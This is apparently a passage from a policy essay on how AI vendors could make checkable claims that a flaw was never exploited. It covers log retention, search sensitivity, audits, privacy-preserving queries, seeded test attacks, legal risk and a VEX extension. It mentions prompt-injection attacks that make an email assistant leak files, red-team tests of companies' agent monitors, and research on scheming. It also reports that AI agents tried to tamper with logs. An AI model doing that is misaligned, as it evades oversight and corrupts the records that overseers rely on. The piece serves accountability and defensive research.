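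The same methods could still work for checking claims about exploitation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists claims that Apollo thinks developers must be able to make, including that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Like "not exploited in the wild", this is a claim that something never happened in a large body of records. It is stricter than most vendors' statements because it also rules out failed attempts.

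### When the vendor redacts the evidence

An evaluator may see all the evidence and still be unable to publish much of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

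A UK parliamentary committee asked for the missing parts. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Redactions had caused much less trouble a year earlier. In its 2025 review, METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions relatively small and justified.

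If METR confirmed a claim of no exploitation but Anthropic redacted the coverage and sensitivity of the search, readers would have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That would still be an improvement, because METR has less to lose from bad news. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR does depend on Anthropic for access to the next investigation, which could make it reluctant to publish harsh findings. Still, METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*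 (2026)).

### Assurance levels

Readers also need to know how hard a checker looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for this:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
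- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes even less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

A vendor's own statement that nobody exploited a flaw has no assurance level, because no auditor has checked it. Interviewing staff and reading records that the vendor picked would provide roughly AAL-1. Running independent queries on the full set of records would bring the check closer to AAL-2. Ruling out that the vendor had hidden or removed evidence would require AAL-4.

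A high assurance level doesn't make up for a weak search. An AAL-4 audit of the vendor that had kept only 30 of 120 days of records could confirm that the vendor had described its search truthfully, but the remaining probability of exploitation would still be about 16%.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of adopting the company's. This matters a lot for exploitation because the answer can depend on how the term is defined. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one no longer holds. If someone later discovers that the jailbreak also works in Welsh, a search that covered only English should no longer count as a clean result.

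### Privacy is the main obstacle

Anthropic could share its test transcripts with METR fairly easily because they mostly record a model working on an exercise. But customers' conversations contain medical questions, unpublished research and legal advice. Letting an outsider read them all would be a serious loss of privacy, and many customers' contracts forbid it.

An outside checker could write a query for the vendor to run inside its own systems, and receive only a count of the matches. A count of zero for the attacker's web address would be useful evidence, and nobody outside the company would have seen a conversation.

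But counts can reveal people too. If seven accounts asked about a certain poison, and six did when the query leaves out Alice's account, then Alice asked. A common defence is to add a small random number to every answer. With one standard setting, this noise is within 1 of zero about 63% of the time and within 5 about 99% of the time. If the true count is 1,000, the noise hardly matters. If the question is whether there was one attack or none, it ruins the answer:

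- If there was no attack, the reported number falls below one half about 70% of the time.
- If there was exactly one, the reported number still falls below one half about 30% of the time.

A result below one half therefore lowers a 20% prior probability of an attack only to about 10%, even if the query would catch every attack. The checker could repeat the query a thousand times and average the results, but that would also expose Alice, so the system has to limit the number of queries. Like random sampling, noisy counts can rule out mass abuse of a jailbreak but not a single theft of a company's email.

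A count also doesn't show what the matches are. Three matches could come from three attackers or from three lecturers quoting the attack. Somebody has to read the matching conversations, but no others. In the earlier example of 500 million conversations, automated filters left about 5,000 for people to read, or one in 100,000. A small group under strict confidentiality rules could read them on the vendor's premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to analyse or summarise information too sensitive to share directly, although the AI can make mistakes that the checker can't see.

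### Proving that the query really ran

If the vendor shares only counts, the checker has to trust it to run the right query on the right data and report the result truthfully. Secure hardware can help with part of this. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs a message containing the program's hash, so the checker can confirm that the agreed program ran and produced the answer.

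The vendor still decides which records to feed into the chip, and it could leave out those that show exploitation. To prevent this, the vendor can commit to its log in advance by regularly sending an outsider the root of the log's Merkle tree, a single code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The program in the chip recomputes the root from the records it receives. If the two roots match, the search covered the log the vendor committed to.

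This combination could also measure how much of the log was searched. Suppose the vendor deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps their hashes. The program could report that the log for the exposure window has 10 million entries, of which 7.5 million have lost their content. The checker would then know, without relying on the vendor's word, that the search covered 25% of the entries.

Both techniques have limits. A commitment doesn't cover activity that the vendor never logged, or attacks that happened before the vendor started sending codes. Researchers have repeatedly broken into secure chips, often with physical access to the machine, and here the vendor owns the machine. The logging system may also record false information. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face incident, and a commitment made afterwards would have preserved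 any altered entries.

### Attacks the vendor doesn't know are tests

A checker can also test the whole process from outside. They open ordinary accounts, carry out known attacks on them and keep a list of those attacks. Months later, the vendor searches its logs, and the checker compares the results with the list.

The test measures coverage and sensitivity together because these attacks, unlike examples planted in stored records, go through logging, retention, searching and human review. If the vendor finds all 60 attacks, the 95% lower confidence bound on coverage times sensitivity is about 95%. If the vendor had already deleted half of its records, about 30 of the 60 would be missing.

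The researchers who discovered a new flaw may have created a test of the vendor's search by accident. They tried the attack on the real product, so their attempts should be in the vendor's logs. If they tell the vendor about only some of their test accounts, a good search should find the rest. There will usually be too few accounts for finding them all to prove much, but missing even one would be an early warning that the search might miss real attacks too.

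Outsiders have already tested companies' monitoring in a similar way. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. In October it reported on another three-week exercise, at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Both exercises tested the monitoring of the companies' own agents, so the results don't show how well either company would find a customer's attack.

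A secret test probably breaks the vendor's terms of use, and the vendor may close the checker's accounts or call the police. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditors who work in good faith. Someone senior at the vendor could also approve the test without telling the team that runs the search. For prompt injection, the checker can attack mailboxes full of invented data. For a bioweapons jailbreak, a successful test would give the checker dangerous instructions, so few people should run one. If the checker tests only the usual kinds of account, the result doesn't apply to attackers who use an account with zero data retention.

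### What vendors object to

Anthropic argues that some of the information behind its safety work, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. That was a serious objection to publishing METR's evidence on research speed. It is a weaker objection to publishing evidence that a vulnerability was never exploited, because a checker can report how many days of logs the vendor searched and how many planted attacks the vendor found without revealing how it trains its models.

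However, those figures could help attackers. If a vendor admits that its search finds only 60% of rewritten jailbreaks, attackers learn that rewriting can help them avoid detection. The checker could publish the overall figure but withhold which kinds of attack the search missed, or delay publication until the vendor has improved the search. Attackers would still learn something, but they can already test the live safeguards themselves, and customers currently have no such figures.

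Vendors can also object that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Vendors usually address this risk by having the checker work on systems they control, so that the checker can draw conclusions without taking a copy of the logs. Anthropic gives METR's staff company equipment, and OpenAI provides a secure on-site environment.

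If customers hold the records, as they do under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an outside checker needs more than access to the vendor. METR could have full access to Anthropic's offices and still have no way to search those records. The vendor could send the checker's query to each customer and add up the counts they return. But if 10,000 companies received the query and 6,000 answered, the checker would have no evidence about the other 4,000.

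## What would a checkable statement contain, and why do vendors rarely issue one?

Few customers will ever inspect a vendor on site, so most have only its public statement to go on. That statement can't prove that nobody exploited the flaw, but it can include enough detail for other people to notice if the vendor is wrong.

### The parts of a checkable statement

Take an invented vendor whose AI assistant reads customers' email. A product update on March 1 creates a flaw that lets planted text in an email make the assistant leak files. A researcher reports it on March 30, and the vendor fixes it on May 29, so the exposure window is 90 days. The vendor deletes records after 30 days and stops deleting them only on the day of the fix. Another 20% of its traffic comes from customers with zero data retention. After searching what is left, the vendor could publish this:

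| Part | What the vendor writes | Who could spot an error |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of exploitation | Any attempt against a real user, even a failed one, but not researchers' tests on their own accounts | Anyone who knows of a case the definition leaves out |
| Exposure window | March 1 to May 29 | A researcher who can show that the attack worked earlier |
| Records | Searched: stored requests from April 30 to May 29. Missing: everything earlier, and all zero-retention traffic | Customers who use a service that the list omits |
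| Search method | Exact match, similarity search and a new classifier, with people reading every hit | Specialists who know wordings it would miss |
| Measured sensitivity | The search found 60 of 60 planted attacks, so at least 95% for attacks of that kind | The outside firm that wrote the planted attacks |
| Flagged cases | 412, of which 371 were researchers' tests, 38 were harmless and 3 are unresolved | Researchers who ran more tests than the vendor counted |
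| Indicators | The reported hidden text, and the log entries an attack would leave | Customers, in their own mailboxes and logs |
| Checker | The name of the outside checker and what they had access to | The checker |
| Review date | November 29, or sooner if someone finds a new variant | Anyone who sees the date pass |

The three unresolved cases mean the vendor can say it confirmed no attack, but not that it found no sign of one. A short version for customers could read: "We searched the records we still had, which cover about 27% of the assistant's use while the flaw existed, and confirmed no attack. We don't know what happened in the other 73%."

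### What the search was worth

The 27% is a third multiplied by 80%, because the vendor had records from 30 of the 90 days and had stored 80% of the traffic on those days. With 95% sensitivity, the search had about a 25% chance of catching a single attack. If the three unresolved cases turn out to be harmless, the formula for a clean search lowers a 20% prior probability of exploitation only to about 16%. If the vendor had kept every record in the window, the same search would have lowered it to about 1.2%.

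Of 1,000 flaws like this one, attackers would have exploited 200. The search would find about 51 of these and miss 149. It would miss about 107 because the vendor had deleted the records, 40 because the vendor had never stored them, and fewer than three because it failed to detect an attack that was in the records. A better search could find only the attacks in that last group.

Starting the hold on deletion earlier would have helped far more:

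| When the vendor stops deleting | Days of records from the window | Coverage | Left from a 20% prior, 95% sensitivity | Left from a 20% prior, perfect search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 30, the day of the report | 90 | 80% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| April 29, a month after the report | 60 | 53% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| May 29, the day of the fix | 30 | 27% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| June 12, two weeks after the fix | 16 | 14% | 17.8% | 17.7% |
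| June 28, a month after the fix | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

A search that caught only one attack in three would provide as much evidence after a hold on March 30 as a perfect search would after a hold on May 29. The vendor can also repeat a poor search next year with better tools if the records still exist.

These figures assume that any attacks were spread evenly over the 90 days and across all customers. If word of the flaw spread and 60% of any attacks came in the last 30 days, the vendor's clean search would leave about 12% instead of 16%. If attackers aimed half their attacks at customers such as law firms and banks, which often insist on zero data retention, it would leave about 17%. The vendor should state the assumption so that readers can change it.

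The indicators can fill some of the gap, because a customer's mailbox may still contain email from March. Suppose customers who account for half the traffic searched their mail for the whole window, had an independent 80% chance of finding any attack on them, and reported nothing. The remaining probability would fall from 16% to about 10%.

A hold on March 30 would require the vendor to act before it knew whether the report was serious. The vendor could make the hold automatic for any credible report. The law firm Greenberg Traurig already suggests something similar for breaches that could lead to lawsuits. Its advice, excerpted in *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025), is to consider a litigation hold (an order to preserve possible evidence) at the start of the investigation.

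### Specific claims are easier to sue over

A vendor's lawyer might well advise against publishing the nine-part table, partly because specific statements can be easier to sue over than vague ones. The software company SolarWinds is an example. Its Orion product spread malicious code to customers in 2020, in an attack widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) reports that in July 2024 the judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "non-actionable corporate puffery", which roughly means talk too vague to sue over. The only claims to survive concerned specific descriptions of access controls and password rules on the company's website.

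SolarWinds had to defend those descriptions for another 16 months. During that time the SEC acknowledged that the company had followed several of the practices it described, including enforcing password complexity. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. So SolarWinds got into the most trouble over its most precise statements, even though some of what it said was true.

But vague statements aren't always safe. On October 22, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies affected by the same attack. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the announcement. The details below come from *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Mukhi, Odell and colleagues, 2024). The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

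| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Attacks "could" lead to a loss of information | It had already been breached, and gaps in its investigation hid the full extent |
| Avaya | $1 million | There was evidence of access to a "limited number" of emails | The intruder was probably a state, and Avaya could examine only 44 of 145 compromised files |
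| Check Point | $995,000 | It encountered intrusions "from time to time", none with a material impact | The intruder was probably a state and had stayed in its network for months |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | The intruder had targeted a few customers and downloaded incomplete source code | The intruder had reached encrypted credentials for about 31,000 customers and taken over half the code of the affected projects |

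Avaya's case is the closest to a log search with missing records. Avaya could examine 30% of the compromised files, about the same share as the invented vendor's 27% of traffic, and the SEC objected that investors weren't told about the rest. Mukhi and colleagues warn that a company may mislead people if it quantifies the impact of an intrusion without mentioning known gaps in its data that could hide something worse. By that reasoning, a vendor that announced "no exploitation in 40 million conversations" without mentioning the 60 deleted days would be taking a risk. The full nine-part statement would be safer because it lists the missing records.

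A vendor can also avoid the problem by giving no numbers. All four companies knew that an intruder had been in their systems, whereas a vendor that never searched for exploitation knows of none and has much less to leave out. The SEC has also become less likely to bring such cases. Two commissioners voted against the four settlements and accused their colleagues of "playing Monday morning quarterback" (judging with hindsight). In 2025 the agency said it would focus on fraudulent disclosure, though lawyers still expected it to scrutinise cybersecurity disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). Even under the narrower policy, a vendor that falsely claimed to have searched could face a fraud case, but the statement "we are not aware of any exploitation" would be hard to challenge.

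### Deceptive claims to customers

SEC cases concern investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US law against deceiving consumers. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the company says what kind of evidence it has, it must have that evidence, so "We searched our logs and found nothing" is deceptive if nobody searched. A literally true statement can also be deceptive if it leaves a false impression, so "no evidence of exploitation" might be risky for a vendor that never looked.

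The FTC has applied this to a company's account of an attack. Blackbaud, which stores donor records for charities, told customers in July 2020 that a ransomware attacker had not obtained bank details or Social Security numbers, but the attacker had taken some of both. In 2023 the SEC charged Blackbaud over its disclosures, and in 2024 the FTC alleged, among other things, that the notice to customers was deceptive.

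Vendors also risk private lawsuits. Tannenbaum and Rudawski write that class actions under consumer protection laws are frequent once a cyber incident becomes public, and that litigants search companies' statements for inconsistencies and omissions. A nine-part statement would give them more to compare. But all of these cases begin with an incident that someone discovered. If an attacker quietly used a prompt injection once and the vendor has deleted the logs, there may never be a plaintiff, even if the vendor's denial was misleading.

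### Why customers don't punish silence

Even without lawsuits, one might expect vendors with good coverage to advertise it, and customers to distrust the others. Suppose ten vendors have coverage of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Customers assume that a vendor that publishes no figure has the average, which is 55%. The five vendors above 55% gain by publishing. The average of the other five is then 30%, so the vendors with 40% and 50% publish too. This continues until only the vendor with 10% stays silent, and customers can infer that its coverage is low. Economists call this unravelling.

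Publishing coverage figures helps a vendor only if customers can trust the figures and notice when they are missing. At present, a vendor could claim 90% coverage and few people could contradict it. Many customers also read "no evidence of exploitation" as a complete denial, so a competitor that honestly reports 27% coverage looks careless by comparison, although it may have searched more. The first vendor to publish such figures would probably lose some customers.

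Vendors also worry about helping attackers. That justifies withholding the exact queries and thresholds, but it hardly justifies withholding the dates for which records are missing, especially once the flaw can no longer be exploited.

### Lawyers and the written report

The figures for a checkable statement would normally come from an internal investigation, which US lawyers try to keep confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue that lawyers dominate the response to cyberattacks partly because they can supposedly keep the findings confidential.

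Courts don't always agree that the findings are protected. In June 2020 a federal court upheld an order requiring Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant on a breach that exposed the data of 106 million applicants, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) notes that wide circulation among non-legal staff, or disclosure to third parties such as the FBI, can also count against the company. A vendor that showed its report to an outside evaluator like METR could weaken its claim to protection in the same way.

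Some law firms have responded by advising clients to write less down. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes one firm's suggestion that clients consider having no investigative report, or else severely limit who receives it. The article objects that this makes the results harder to use inside the company and essentially unavailable outside it. If nobody records which services a search covered, the vendor may be unable to list them a year later, even if it wants to.

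Companies sometimes run two investigations, one for the lawyers and one for ordinary business purposes. Debevoise describes a 2021 case, *Guo Wengui*, in which this approach failed. The firm hired by the lawyers had done most of the response work, and the court saw no evidence that the other firm had done any. An AI vendor using this approach would need its engineers to do a real investigation of their own. That investigation would be a good place to measure coverage and run a seeded test, since the vendor needs both for its monitoring whether or not anyone sues. Privilege also protects communications rather than the underlying facts, so the vendor can publish how many days of logs it searched. Its lawyers may still worry that publishing some findings would weaken the protection for others.

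*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz and colleagues, proposes changing the law to remove this conflict. According to the abstract, companies would get confidentiality protections but would have to disclose "specific forensic evidence and analysis" after an attack. For an AI flaw, the vendor could keep its lawyers' discussions private but would have to publish facts like those in the table. But the proposal is for companies that have suffered a cyberattack, so lawmakers would have to extend it to vendors that say no attack occurred.

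### What VEX could carry

Software vendors already have a machine-readable format, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), for short statements about flaws. A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular flaw: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) requires every VEX document to name its author, give the dates it was first issued and last updated, and have a version number that goes up with every change.

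VEX's rules would have prevented some of the confusion over EchoLeak, when several outlets reworded Microsoft's denial and readers couldn't easily tell where each version came from. A VEX document has one named author, who should sign it cryptographically. Outside parties can write one too, so a checker or researcher could publish a different answer in the same format. Under VEX, readers must not assume a default status for a product that has no statement.

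VEX records whether a flaw affects a product. Despite its name, it has no data element for whether anyone has exploited the flaw. An author could mention a log search in the optional status notes, but only as free text, which a customer's software can't easily compare.

VEX also suits model-level flaws poorly. An author who marks a product "not affected" normally picks one of five standard reasons. Four concern whether the vulnerable component or code is present, can run, or can be controlled by an attacker. The other requires built-in protections that "completely prevent exploitation based on known attack vectors". Anthropic's classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, which falls just short of that standard. "Fixed" is also too strong for a jailbreak, because someone may soon reword it to get around the fix.

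An extension for past exploitation would need only a few more fields. With the invented vendor's answers, it might look like this:

| Field | Allowed values | Invented vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation finding | Confirmed; searched, none confirmed; search under way; not searched | Searched, none confirmed |
| Exposure window | Two dates | March 1 to May 29 |
| Coverage | 0 to 100% | 27% |
| Seeded test | Cases found and cases planted | 60 of 60 |
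| Unresolved cases | A number | 3 |
| Outside checker | A name, or none | The checker's name |
| Review date | A date | November 29 |

A customer's software could combine the coverage and test result with the customer's own prior estimate to calculate the remaining probability of exploitation. "Not searched" may be the most useful value, because a vendor that never looked would have to either admit it or make the kind of false claim the FTC can act on.

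Vendors could still decline to fill in the extension. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls issuing VEX information "a business decision for most suppliers", and vendors would be less willing to fill in an extension that exposes gaps in their logs than to issue the original VEX.

### Incident reports and proposals for AI

Published incident reports have room for more detail than VEX, but no fixed structure. After the SolarWinds attack, Mimecast's *Report on Our Security Incident Investigation* named Mandiant as the outside firm involved and stated that the company had no evidence that the intruder accessed email or archives it held for customers. That statement identifies who checked and specifies which data it covers, but it doesn't say how much of the relevant activity the logs recorded. Anthropic's account of its contractor chats is closer to a checkable statement, but it gives no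 measured sensitivity.

In the most relevant proposal for AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Auditors and companies could publish a summary or redacted version and give the full one to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. Including the exact queries only in the full version would ease the worry about revealing detection methods. The proposal covers AI companies' safety and security claims in general, so someone would still have to write the part on past exploitation.

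Vendors could promise such statements in advance in their vulnerability disclosure policies, but few vendors have a policy that clearly covers AI flaws. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors and classed only 17% as proactive, meaning that the vendor specifies which AI flaws it wants reported. Another 44% don't mention AI flaws, and 39% reject reports of them or have no disclosure channel.

Big customers may be better placed to change this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, and a bank or hospital could similarly require the nine parts in its contract with a vendor. Enterprise customers have bargaining power, since Anthropic relaxed its retention rule within three months of their objections. The contract could also oblige customers who keep their own records to preserve them when the vendor reports a flaw, search them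 for its indicators and report the result. In the invented case, if every zero-retention customer had kept such records and the vendor had stopped deleting on March 30, the remaining probability would have been 1.2% instead of 5.7%.
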